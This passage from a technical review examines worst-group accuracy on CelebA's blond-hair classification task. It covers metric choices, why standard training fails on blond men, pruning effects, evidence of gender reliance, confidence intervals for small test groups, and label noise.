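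The simplest answer is to publish average accuracy next to WGA, as Sagawa and colleagues did. If a single number is necessary, one compromise is ordered weighted averaging, a rule that Monnier and colleagues discuss. It sorts the groups' accuracies and weights them by rank. With a weight of 0.7 on the worst group and 0.1 on each of the others, Model B scores 83.5% and the degraded version 80%. This protects the worst group less than WGA does, since gains totalling seven points in the other groups can offset a one-point loss in the worst.

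A harder objection is that replacing Model A with Model B would add more errors than it removes. It would correct the answers for 63 blond men but add about 1,037 errors on everyone else, or about 16 new errors for each one removed. If all errors matter equally and the test set has the same mix of people as the system's future users, Model A does less harm.

Himmelreich and colleagues give reasons not to weight groups by size. Disadvantaged groups tend to be underrepresented in data, so a group that supplies few test images may include many people. Size weighting can also remove nearly all protection from a small group. They examine a proposal by Michael Kearns and colleagues that accepts a model as fair if, for every group $G$,

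$$\alpha(G)\,\lvert m(G) - m(\cdot) \rvert < \epsilon$$

where $\alpha(G)$ is the group's share of the population, $m(G)$ the model's performance on it, and $m(\cdot)$ its performance overall. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, any group smaller than 1% passes whatever happens to it. Blond men are 0.9% of CelebA's test set. For the classifier that misses all of them and gets everyone else right, the left-hand side is $0.009 \times 0.991$, or about 0.0089, and the model passes.

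Such a rule can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is 15% accurate on a group and 85% accurate overall. If the group supplies 1% of the data, the weighted difference is 0.007. If researchers collect more images until the group supplies 20%, and the two accuracies stay the same, the weighted difference rises to 0.14 and the model looks less fair only because of the added images.

These replies are strongest for groups that face discrimination, and it is hard to argue that blond male celebrities do. For CelebA, the better reason to look at worst-group accuracy is that it exposes a reliance on gender that could do more harm in a different mixture of faces. If the mixture is known and stable, the objection about numbers still has force, and an operator could reasonably choose Model A.

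The last objection is that WGA treats all errors as equally serious. In face recognition, a false match can let a stranger into someone's account, while a false non-match may only mean that the user has to try again. Similarly, for predicting reoffending, Monnier and colleagues consider the false-positive rate the natural base metric if the main concern is wrongful imprisonment, and they suggest a rule that is sensitive to large gaps between groups.

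Costs are easy to add to the blond-hair task because each group can suffer only one kind of error. A classifier can miss blond people, and it can wrongly call non-blond people blond. Giving each group a cost $c_g$ turns the score into

$$\max_g \; c_g\,(1 - \text{Acc}_g)$$

which should be as low as possible. With all costs equal to 1, this is simply one minus WGA, and Model B's worst group is blond men, with an error rate of 20%. If wrongly calling someone blond cost three times as much as missing a blond person, the worst group would be non-blond women, whose 9% error rate would count as 27%. Hair colour gives no obvious basis for setting such costs, so equal costs are a reasonable default for this task.

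## Why standard training fails on blond men

A network can learn to classify nearly all the blond men in CelebA's training set, rare as they are, and still fail on new ones. In the best-known experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50 for 50 epochs. It classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly, so it got at most about two of the 1,387 blond men wrong, but it recognised only 41.1% of the blond men in the test set.

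### Memorised exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, attribute the gap to memorisation. They argue that the network learns a cue that works for most images and fits the exceptions through details peculiar to each one, such as an unusual background or a particular face. Those details don't recur in new photographs, so the network can rely only on the general cue.

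CelebA has about twenty photographs per person, so its 1,387 training images of blond men could come from as few as 70 people. A network could fit many of these images by recognising the person, which wouldn't help at test time because the test set contains different celebrities.

Sagawa and colleagues also ran standard training with a weight penalty a thousand times stronger and with a single epoch, which shows what it does when the model can't memorise the training data.

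| Standard training | Average, training | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 epochs, usual penalty | 100.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| One epoch | 91.3% | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |

With the strong penalty, the network misclassified most of the blond men in the training set, about 827 of them, which lowered its average training accuracy by only half a percentage point. Its accuracy on blond men was almost the same in the training and test sets, so little memorisation remained, but the penalty did not improve test accuracy on this group.

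After one epoch, accuracy on blond men was even lower. Their training accuracy is probably below their test accuracy because the program recorded it during the epoch, while the weights were still improving. Average training accuracy is also below average test accuracy.

The general pattern that the network learns first already fails on blond men, so memorisation is not the original cause of the failure. Memorisation later hides the failure from anyone who looks only at training accuracy. Some of what the network learns after the first epoch also helps with new faces. The 50-epoch model recognised 74 of the 180 blond men in the test set, compared with 45 for the one-epoch model.

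### A model with three kinds of feature

Why would a network memorise blond men when it could learn to read hair colour equally well on everyone? The 2020 paper by Sagawa and colleagues answers this with a linear model simple enough to analyse exactly. Each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both equal to $+1$ or $-1$. In most examples $a = y$, and in the exceptions $a = -y$. The classifier sees neither value directly. It sees three kinds of feature:

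$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right)$$

The core feature is a noisy indicator of the label, just as visible hair is a noisy indicator of the Blond_Hair label. The spurious feature is a noisy indicator of the attribute. The $N$ noise features carry no information about either, but when $N$ is large, they distinguish every example from the others, so a classifier can use them to memorise individual examples.

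The classifier multiplies the features by weights $w$, adds them up, and predicts the sign of the result. An example's margin is $y\,(w \cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct and large when it is confident. Many choices of $w$ can classify every training example correctly. Long training with cross-entropy approaches, up to scale, the one with the smallest weights that still gives every example a margin of at least 1:

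$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

In a small numerical case, 10 of 1,000 training examples are exceptions, the spurious feature has no noise, the core feature has $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, and the fingerprints have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

- **Using the spurious feature.** A weight of 1 gives the 990 ordinary examples a margin of 1, at a cost of $1^2 = 1$. The 10 exceptions have a margin of $-1$, so their fingerprints must add 2 each, at a cost of $2^2 = 4$ each. The total is 41.
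- **Using the core feature.** A weight of 1 leaves about half of all examples short of the required margin because of the noise. Making up the difference through their fingerprints costs about 500, and no other weight on the core feature brings the total below about 460.

The classifier that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise far less, only 10 examples. The features that identify a new exception are orthogonal to those of the memorised examples, so the classifier predicts from the spurious feature alone and gets the exception wrong.

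If 500 of the 1,000 examples were exceptions, the spurious feature would not help predict the label. The squared size of the weights would then be at least 1,000 for any solution without the core feature, but still about 460 for one that uses it. Sagawa and colleagues prove more generally that the squared size of the weights grows with the number of exceptions for a classifier that uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples for one that uses the core feature. They also show that the error on the worst group is at least two-thirds when at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, and $N$ is large enough.

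CelebA meets these conditions only loosely. About one image in 117 shows a blond man, which is rare but much less extreme than the conditions assume. The assumption that the spurious feature, Male, is less noisy than Blond_Hair is plausible, since the two annotators who relabelled 1,000 CelebA images disagreed about Blond_Hair more than four times as often as about Male.

The model also fits CelebA less well because gender alone matches the hair label for only 55% of training images, so a network that ignored hair would have to memorise tens of thousands of non-blond women. A more likely shortcut is a combined rule, such as predicting blond only when the hair is light and the face looks like a woman's. If the network classifies women's hair correctly, the only exceptions to this rule are the 1,387 blond men.

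### Why a larger network can do worse

The model also predicts that a classifier's size affects whether reweighting works. Reweighting gives the exceptions as much total weight in training as the ordinary examples. A classifier without noise features can't memorise examples, so reweighting forces it to use the core feature. With enough noise features, it can memorise the exceptions instead. Their losses then approach zero, and multiplying them by a large weight changes little.

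Sagawa and colleagues trained small ResNet10 networks on CelebA with reweighting and varied the width, meaning the number of channels in each layer, from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. As the width grew, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose above 60%, even though the average error improved.

A simulation tested the cause directly, using 3,000 artificial examples, 10% of which were exceptions to the spurious correlation. Worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at about 55% for large ones. Larger models no longer did worse when the spurious feature was replaced with pure noise, or when all groups were the same size.

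Network size does not explain why standard training fails, however. Networks trained without reweighting misclassified more than half of the worst group in CelebA at every width, including widths too small to memorise the training set. Training on the plain average does not push a small network to rely on the core feature, because errors on 0.85% of the images barely raise the average loss. The result on size explains why reweighting stops working in large networks.

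### Gradient starvation

The linear model describes where training ends. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how it gets there. For a single image with margin $m$, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and the image's influence on the next change to the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. An image that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore has almost no further influence on training, whichever cue the network relies on. If one cue is quick to learn, the images that contain it soon stop contributing, and the network gets too little gradient to learn other useful features in those images.

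In CelebA, a network could classify the 66,874 non-blond men as non-blond just by recognizing that they are men. It would then learn little from those images about how light and dark hair look on men. The blond men would still have large losses, but a batch of 128 images contains only about one of them.

The formal definition uses the strength $s_i$ of feature $i$ in the training data and the network's final response $z_j^*$ to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

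$$\frac{\partial z_j^*}{\partial (s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. *Gradient Starvation* proves that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when they are slightly coupled, meaning that they overlap in the same examples. The proof treats the network as a linear function of its weights, an approximation that suits very wide networks.

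The paper proposes penalizing the network's outputs instead of its weights, which discourages the network from becoming ever more confident through one cue. Over ten runs on CelebA, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24% and lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%.

The improvement is large, but it is weak evidence that starvation in particular causes the failure. The version of the penalty used on CelebA pulls the network's outputs towards a target value, and the researchers tuned the target and the penalty's strength separately for blond and non-blond images. Separate targets can make the network more likely to label any face blond, which would improve accuracy on blond men even if starvation had nothing to do with the failure.

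### The case against cross-entropy

In the three-feature model, the core feature is noisy and the classifier has more weights than training examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that neither condition is necessary for shortcut learning. In their task, one feature always equals the label, a second feature (the shortcut) matches the label 90% of the time but has values ten times as large, and another 298 features are noise. The classifier had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, and could have reached zero loss using the perfect feature alone.

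Even so, it relied on the shortcut. Its training accuracy was 100%, but it scored below 40%, worse than guessing, on new examples where the shortcut usually gave the wrong answer. Training for 50,000 epochs did not help.

The cause is again the preference for small weights. Because the shortcut's values are ten times as large, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the output. The noise features can then correct the shortcut's errors on the training examples. Puli and colleagues prove that under such conditions the classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature, even when it has fewer weights than there are training examples.

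One possible explanation is that cross-entropy loss keeps falling as margins grow, even when they are very unequal across examples. In the model behind this explanation, a classifier with the same margin on every example must use only the feature that perfectly predicts the label. The proposed fix is therefore to use losses that start to rise again once a margin passes a chosen value.

This applies to CelebA only to the extent that the hair colour in the picture determines the label, which Puli and colleagues explicitly assume. If annotators disagree about one face in ten, hair colour doesn't fully determine the label, and gender helps predict which label the annotator chose for a doubtful face. CelebA's training set has 3.1 non-blond women for each blond woman and 48 non-blond men for each blond man. Suppose a certain shade of hair is ten times as common in images labelled blond as in the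 others, for both sexes. A woman with this shade then has a 76% chance of being labelled blond, and a man has a 17% chance.

The classifier with the lowest possible average loss would use this difference. Some reliance on gender, or on features correlated with it, may therefore be optimal for the standard training objective, and a better loss function would not remove it. Starvation and the preference for small weights are still needed to explain errors on men with plainly blond hair.

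### What pruning does to the group

Pruning sets most of a network's weights to zero so that it needs less memory and computing power. In 2020 it looked like another threat to accuracy on small groups. For *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, published that year, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on the blond-hair task and removed up to 99% of the weights during training. Removing 95% lowered average accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table gives the error rates, averaged over ten models, and the number of extra errors, calculated from CelebA's test counts.

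| Error | Full network | 95% pruned | Extra errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blond men missed | 62.65% | 67.92% | 9 |
| Blond women missed | 19.09% | 26.78% | 191 |
| Non-blond men called blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 35 |
| Non-blond women called blond | 4.12% | 4.39% | 26 |

In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, pruning raised the network's miss rate by about five percentage points for blond men and almost eight for blond women, so the results don't show that blond men suffered most. They concluded that compression sacrifices rare groups to preserve overall performance. They emphasised that false positives rose by 49.54% among men but only 6.32% among women, and connected this to the scarcity of blond men. But the false positives among men are non-blond men classified as blond, and non-blond men make up 41% of the training set.

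Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, checked the broader claim with longer training and a better pruning method. They found no significant increase in bias after removing 90 to 95% of the weights. In networks trained on a single attribute, including blond hair, pruning at any level had very little effect on bias.

Their main measure, bias amplification, can miss a decline in accuracy on blond men. For this task, it is the share of women among people the network classifies as blond, minus the share among those labelled blond. The measure falls from 1.4 percentage points to almost zero after pruning when calculated from the error rates of Hooker and colleagues. The pruned networks miss more blond men, but they also classify more non-blond men as blond, and the two errors offset each other. The later study is therefore good evidence that careful pruning need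 not exaggerate stereotypes, but it doesn't establish what happens to worst-group accuracy.

### Does low accuracy on blond men show reliance on gender?

All of these explanations depend on the network using gender, or something like it, as a cue. People often infer this from the low score itself, but that is valid only if they can rule out other causes.

Only 15% of the training images have the blond label, so "not blond" is the safer prediction for any doubtful face, male or female. The full networks of Hooker and colleagues missed 63% of blond men but 19% of blond women, and the overall rarity of blond hair can't explain that difference. Blond hair is much rarer among men, which could explain it, but only if the network responds to gender or to something correlated with it.

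**The decision threshold.** A classifier normally labels a face blond when the predicted probability exceeds 0.5, but the task doesn't require that cut-off. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) multiplies each class's score by a factor before comparing them, which moves the cut-off without retraining. On CelebA, this raised a standard model's worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered its average accuracy. Iofinova and colleagues likewise reduced bias amplification by resetting one threshold per attribute, without using gender. A score of 41% therefore understates how well the network can detect blond hair on men.

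The threshold can't be the whole explanation either, because it is the same for men and women. The error rates in the table allow a rough estimate of how much it contributes. Assume that the network's scores follow bell curves of equal width in all four groups. The network calls 4.12% of non-blond women blond. If men had a lower threshold that produced the same rate for non-blond men, the network would recognise about 62% of blond men instead of 37%, compared with 81% of blond women. On this assumption, a little over half of the gap arises because men's scores are lower overall, and the rest because the scores separate blond from non-blond hair less well in men than in women.

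Some of that weaker separation could come from men whom annotators wrongly labelled blond. A network that classifies their hair correctly would then appear to fail on them. Wrong labels probably don't explain most of the misses, because group DRO reached 88.3% on the same 180 images with the same labels. This argument would fail only if the label errors followed a pattern that a network could learn, such as annotators often labelling men's light brown hair as blond.

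The remaining explanation is a cue that differs between men and women, possibly makeup, facial hair or hair length. Le and colleagues' classifier did even worse on bearded blond people than on blond men as a whole, which suggests that facial hair matters. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO with labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes in place of gender, and still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups. Correcting for lipstick therefore gives much of the benefit of correcting for gender, so the success of a correction doesn't identify which cue the classifier uses.

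Hair length could matter because the network has learned that blond hair is usually long, or because short hair shows less of its colour. In the second case, the network would not be using a shortcut.

Editing a photograph can distinguish between some of these possibilities because it changes one property of a face and leaves the others alone. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to change the sex-related features of faces from CelebA's test set, such as facial hair, jawline and brow ridge. They started with 720 pairs of original and edited images, balanced across the four groups. Five annotators rejected the poor edits, which left 230 pairs. Five others judged that the edit had changed the apparent sex in 96.5% of the pairs and preserved hair colour and smiling in about 96% of the checks.

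The table shows how often the edit changed a network's prediction. It also shows the gap between men and women on the ordinary test set, either among blond people or among non-blond people, whichever is larger. In this task, the larger gap is almost certainly the one among blond people.

| Training | Average accuracy | Predictions changed by the edit | Gap between men and women (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
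| Standard | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 |
| Standard, with edited images added | 95.41% | 4.65% | 44.71 |
| Penalty for changing the prediction after an edit | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 |

The standard network changed its answer for about one pair in ten, although the hair colour was usually the same. This is evidence that the network responds to sex-related features, and it is much more direct than a low score. It doesn't prove which of those features the network responds to. The editing model tended to remove makeup when it made a woman's face look more masculine, and the annotators accepted such pairs, so makeup may have caused some of the changed answers.

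The edited features also seem to explain only part of the gap. If the 230 pairs were still balanced and every changed prediction was for a blond person, predictions would have changed for about 21% of blond people, less than half of the 47-point gap. When training nearly eliminated the edit's effect on the network's predictions, the gap barely changed or even grew.

Jung and colleagues suggest that the network relies on an attribute that correlates with sex but that the edit leaves unchanged, and name hair length as the likely example. They prove that if the edit never changes a classifier's prediction, the gap between men and women can't exceed the largest change that attribute could cause. The proof assumes that, apart from such attributes, blond hair looks the same on men and women and the label means the same for both. It therefore excludes worse labels and less visible hair by assumption,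 without testing for them.

The last two rows have another possible explanation. The same editing model produced the training and test edits, so the networks may have learned to ignore that model's typical changes while still responding to gender in real photographs. If so, we could infer little about hair length from the persistent gap.

Standard networks respond to features that differ between men and women, and these features contribute to the errors on blond men, but the evidence does not show how much is due to the face and how much to the hair. A useful test would compare accuracy on blond men with long hair and blond women with short hair. If hair length is the main cue, accuracy should be lower on the women. CelebA has no label for hair length, so researchers cannot make this comparison using only the standard four groups.

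## How far to trust a score from 180 images with noisy labels

Most published scores for blond men in CelebA come from the same 180 test photographs, some of which the annotators probably mislabelled. A different 180 would have given somewhat different scores.

### The margin of error

Suppose a classifier recognises 160 of the 180 blond men, an accuracy of 88.9%. Its accuracy on all photographs of this kind may be higher or lower, because the test set is only a sample of them. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values. The Wilson interval, which also works for accuracies near 100%, is

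$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured accuracy, $n$ the number of images, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 160 out of 180 it runs from 83.5% to 92.7%. If researchers drew many samples of 180 and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

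The same accuracy measured on the 9,767 non-blond women would have an interval from 88.3% to 89.5%. A margin of one point either way would require about 3,800 test photographs of blond men, and CelebA has only 1,749 across all three splits.

This uncertainty is far too small to change the main results. Sagawa and colleagues' standard model correctly classified 74 of the 180 blond men, which gives an interval of 34.2% to 48.4%. Their group DRO model correctly classified 159, which gives an interval of 82.8% to 92.2%.

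A difference of one or two points is harder to trust, and competing methods often differ by no more than that. Puli and colleagues compared seven ways of training on this task, and five scored between 79.4% and 82.8%, a range of about six images.

Separate intervals are not the best way to compare two models, however. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) point out in *meval* that models tested on the same images give paired results, which need different statistics. A common choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that is right on any such image. The table shows how large a lead has to be before it is significant at the 5% level.

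| Images on which the models disagree | Smallest significant split | Lead in images | Lead in points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 12 | 6.7 |

If two trained models disagree on five images and the same model is right every time, the difference is still not significant at the 5% level, because five coin tosses all land the same way 6% of the time. A lead of one or two points on this group is fewer than five of the 180 images, so it can never be significant.

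### Several photographs of one person

These calculations treat the 180 images as independent, which they aren't, because CelebA has about twenty photographs of each person. A classifier that misses a blond man in one photograph will often miss him in the next, because his face, beard and haircut look much the same. A second photograph of him therefore gives less information about the classifier's accuracy on blond men than a photograph of someone else would.

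Chakraborty and colleagues published group counts of images, not people. If each man had twenty photographs, nine men would be enough to fill the group. The real number of men is probably higher, since a man may be blond in only some of his photographs.

Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of photographs per person, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a classifier's results on two photographs of the same person. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The table assumes $\rho = 0.3$ and an accuracy of 88.9%, and uses a simpler formula for the margin, $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n_{\text{eff}}}$.

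| Men in the group | Photographs of each | Effective sample size | 95% margin (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 180 | 1 | 180 | ±4.6 |
| 90 | 2 | 138 | ±5.2 |
| 36 | 5 | 82 | ±6.8 |
| 18 | 10 | 49 | ±8.8 |

The correlation is a guess, so the table shows only the rough size of the problem. If the 180 images show a few dozen men, the usual confidence interval is too narrow by perhaps a third. McNemar's test is too lenient for the same reason.

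Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of images in CelebA that are the same photograph, often with different brightness or other edits. If these pairs are spread evenly over the dataset, about nine of the 180 images have a duplicate.

A researcher can get a realistic interval by resampling people instead of images. The researcher draws men from the group at random, with replacement, takes all the photographs of each man drawn, and recalculates the accuracy. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This is a version of the bootstrap, a method for estimating uncertainty by resampling data. It relies on CelebA's identity labels, which contain errors too. A cleaned version that Wu and colleagues mention has about 5,100 fewer images than the original.

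### Variation between training runs

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the images, so the same recipe produces a different classifier each time. Researchers often repeat the training with different seeds, the numbers that determine these choices, and report the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The standard deviation measures how much the score varies between training runs. It doesn't include the margin of error from having only 180 test images, because every run is tested on the same ones.

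For standard training, Puli and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 72.8% with a standard deviation of 9.4 points over two seeds. The two runs therefore differed by about 13 points if 9.4 is the sample standard deviation, or about 19 if it is the population standard deviation. The choice of test images can't have caused the difference.

For one of their own methods, they report 82.8% with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. That is good evidence that the method is stable, but it says nothing about how well the 180 photographs represent other blond men. The two sources of error combine roughly as

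$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{s^2}{k}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $k$ the number of runs. In this case the standard error is about 2.9 points, which makes the 95% margin nearly six points either way. Almost all of it comes from the first term. A hundred more runs would barely reduce it, except that runs which fail on different images partly cancel each other's errors.

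Which term matters depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to know which recipe does best on these 180 pictures can ignore the first term, but the answer then applies only to these pictures. Choosing settings by their scores on 182 validation images adds more noise of the same kind.

### The lowest of several noisy scores

Worst-group accuracy has a further problem, which is that the minimum of several estimates tends to be too low. Suppose a classifier is exactly 90% accurate on each of four groups, and each group has 180 test images. The standard error of each measured accuracy is 2.24 points. Some groups will come out above 90% by luck and others below, and worst-group accuracy picks the unluckiest. The lowest of four independent normal values lies on average 1.03 standard errors below their mean, so the expected score is

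$$90 - 1.03 \times 2.24 \approx 87.7\%$$

No group has an accuracy of 87.7%. The expected score would be 86.9% with 100 images per group, as in the CelebA\* test set of Yazdan Parast and colleagues.

The downward bias in measured worst-group accuracy is smaller on the official CelebA test set because three of its four groups are large, so their measured accuracies vary little by chance. If the true accuracy were 90% in all four groups, the expected worst-group accuracy would be about 88.9%.

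The bias also shrinks when one group is clearly worse than the others. If the true accuracy is 85% on blond men and 92% on every other group, blond men will almost always have the lowest measured score, and the bias is less than a hundredth of a point. If the other groups are at 87%, the bias is about half a point. The 41.1% for standard training is practically free of this bias, but scores for methods that bring the groups close together may be too low by up to a point. Comparing these methods with standard training therefore slightly understates the improvement.

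Fairness measures that compare groups have a related flaw. Kristian Lum, Yunfeng Zhang and Amanda Bower, cited by Himmelreich and colleagues, found that these measures exaggerate real gaps and show gaps even where performance is identical.

### The optimist's and the pessimist's score

Himmelreich and colleagues propose to build the margin of error into the score itself. They require accuracy above some cut-off $c$ in every group, and then ask who has to prove it. The optimist presumes that the model meets the cut-off until the data show otherwise. The pessimist presumes that it doesn't. With the standard error $\text{SE}_g = \sqrt{\text{Acc}_g(1-\text{Acc}_g)/n_g}$, the highest cut-off that each would accept is

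$$c_{\text{optimist}} = \min_g \left(\text{Acc}_g + 1.64\,\text{SE}_g\right), \qquad c_{\text{pessimist}} = \min_g \left(\text{Acc}_g - 1.64\,\text{SE}_g\right)$$

The factor 1.64 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level. The table shows the results of the formulas for a hypothetical model, using CelebA's test counts.

| Group | Measured accuracy | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
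| Non-blond women | 92.0% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| Non-blond men | 94.0% | 93.6% | 94.4% |
| Blond women | 90.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Blond men | 88.9% | 85.0% | 92.7% |

Worst-group accuracy is 88.9%. Using the lower bound for each group's accuracy, it falls to 85.0%, and blond men are the worst group. Using the upper bounds, it rises to 91.0%, and blond women are the worst group because the upper bound for blond men is higher.

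If a model recognises 80% of 180 blond men and does better on everyone else, the optimist's score is 84.9% and the pessimist's is 75.1%. With ten times as many blond men and the same accuracy, the scores become 81.5% and 78.5%. Because more data lowers the optimist's score, a company that wants a high score on that measure has a reason not to collect more.

Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this danger. In their experiments on standard fairness datasets, both scores nevertheless tended to rise as they kept more data from the group that determined the score. They also trained the models on the growing samples, so the models probably improved at the same time. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who train on new data, but it doesn't remove the incentive for someone testing a finished model.

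The formulas need two corrections before anyone uses them on very small groups. When a model gets every image in a group right, the standard error is zero, so the pessimist certifies 100% accuracy even if the group has only one image. For that one image, the Wilson formula with the same $z$ gives a lower bound of 27%. The optimist's test also needs a correction for the number of groups. If four groups all have a true accuracy exactly at the cut-off, at least one will fail the test by chance about 19% of the time, rather than 5%. The pessimist's test doesn't need this correction, because every group has to pass.

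The pessimist's score is more useful for the blond-hair task because the usual claim is that a method has made the classifier reliable on blond men. The optimist's score is better for testing the opposite claim, that a classifier fails. The standard model of Sagawa and colleagues has an upper bound of 47% on blond men, so it misclassifies more than half of them even by the optimist's score.

### Tools for subgroup reports

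Researchers no longer have to program these calculations themselves, because Sutariya and Petersen have published a toolbox that does them. It needs a table of predictions, correct labels and attributes, but not the model. It is designed for medical images but works for other classifiers. It calculates Wilson intervals for accuracies and can use the bootstrap for other measures. The user sets a minimum group size and the largest number of attributes to combine.

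The toolbox also uses a permutation test to check whether a group's result differs from that of a comparison group. The test shuffles the images between the two groups many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. The toolbox then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

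The toolbox compares a subgroup with the images that differ from it in every defining attribute. If the attributes are hair and gender, it compares blond men with non-blond women, and any difference could be due to either attribute. Splitting the images by gender alone and measuring the true-positive rate is better because it compares blond men with blond women.

In one of Sutariya and Petersen's examples, a network that reads chest X-rays wrongly classified sick patients as healthy more often in some racial groups than in others. But they found no significant difference between the groups in how well its scores separated healthy from sick patients. The groups had similar ROC curves, but the common threshold fell at different points on them. The same check on CelebA would help separate the effect of the threshold from a real difficulty in recognizing blond hair on men.

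*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers a stronger guarantee when there are many groups, with accuracy bounds that hold for every group simultaneously at, say, 95% confidence in large samples. The method resamples the test set many times and records the largest change in any group's accuracy each time, after adjusting for group size. It calculates the bounds from these changes, which show how large the biggest error in the groups' accuracy estimates is likely to be.

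Such bounds are unstable for very small groups, so the method treats groups below a chosen threshold more cautiously. In one example, the threshold is 1% of the data. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's test set, so they would fall just below it.

They also provide a less strict method for flagging groups that may have a problem. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. They applied it to COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending, using data on 6,781 defendants in 58 overlapping groups by race, gender and age. It flagged groups whose false-positive rate was at least five points above average, with the false discovery rate held to 10%.

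CelebA's usual four groups need only a small correction for multiple comparisons. Dividing the 5% error rate by four widens the Wilson interval for 160 correct out of 180 from 83.5–92.7% to 81.7–93.5%. The more elaborate methods become worthwhile when researchers search many attributes for a weak group, as Le and colleagues did with 28.

### How consistent the labels are

A larger test set would narrow all these intervals, but it wouldn't correct wrong labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists CelebA's inconsistent and partly inaccurate labels as one of the difficulties of the blond-hair task.

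Wu and colleagues made the most detailed check. They had two annotators label 1,000 images, and the two disagreed about Blond_Hair on 101 of them (10%), compared with 2.3% for Male. The 10% is an average over all faces, most of which have hair that nobody would call blond. If each annotator labelled about 15% of faces blond, as CelebA does, then at least one of them called about 200 faces blond, and they disagreed on about half of them.

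That figure probably exaggerates the problem in CelebA, because the two annotators had no agreed definition of blond and saw images cropped to the face, which can cut off much of the hair. The figure does show that the line between blond and light brown is partly subjective.

The duplicates can be used to check CelebA's labels, because both pictures in a pair show the same face and should have identical labels. Wu and colleagues found contradictory Blond_Hair labels in 112 of the 5,068 pairs (2.2%) and contradictory Male labels in 12 (0.2%).

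Here too, the average makes blond labels look more reliable than they are. Wu and colleagues report 1,606 blond labels among the images in these pairs, so 747 pairs have two blond labels and 112 have one. The labels therefore disagree in 13% of the 859 pairs with any blond label. Unless editing changed the apparent hair colour, one label in each of those 112 pairs must be wrong. If the blond label is the wrong one half the time, these disagreements imply that 3.5% of blond labels are wrong. That estimate excludes any mistakes that annotators made on both copies of an image.

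Wu and colleagues measured label errors directly by having two people relabel at least 500 images for each value of an attribute and settle their disagreements. They did this only for the 12 attributes on which their annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. Blond_Hair did not meet that threshold, so their audit gives no error rate for it.

Gray_Hair is the only hair colour in the audit. Of the images labelled grey, 17% were mislabelled, compared with 3.8% of those labelled not grey. The blond labels could be more or less accurate than the grey ones. They are about as consistent across duplicate images, but the two annotators disagreed about blond almost three times as often as about grey.

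Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, carefully examined 100 random CelebA images and found a mistake in 15. They checked only the labels for necklaces, neckties, eyeglasses, beards and smiles, so this result doesn't show how often the blond and male labels are wrong.

### Why errors gather in the rare group

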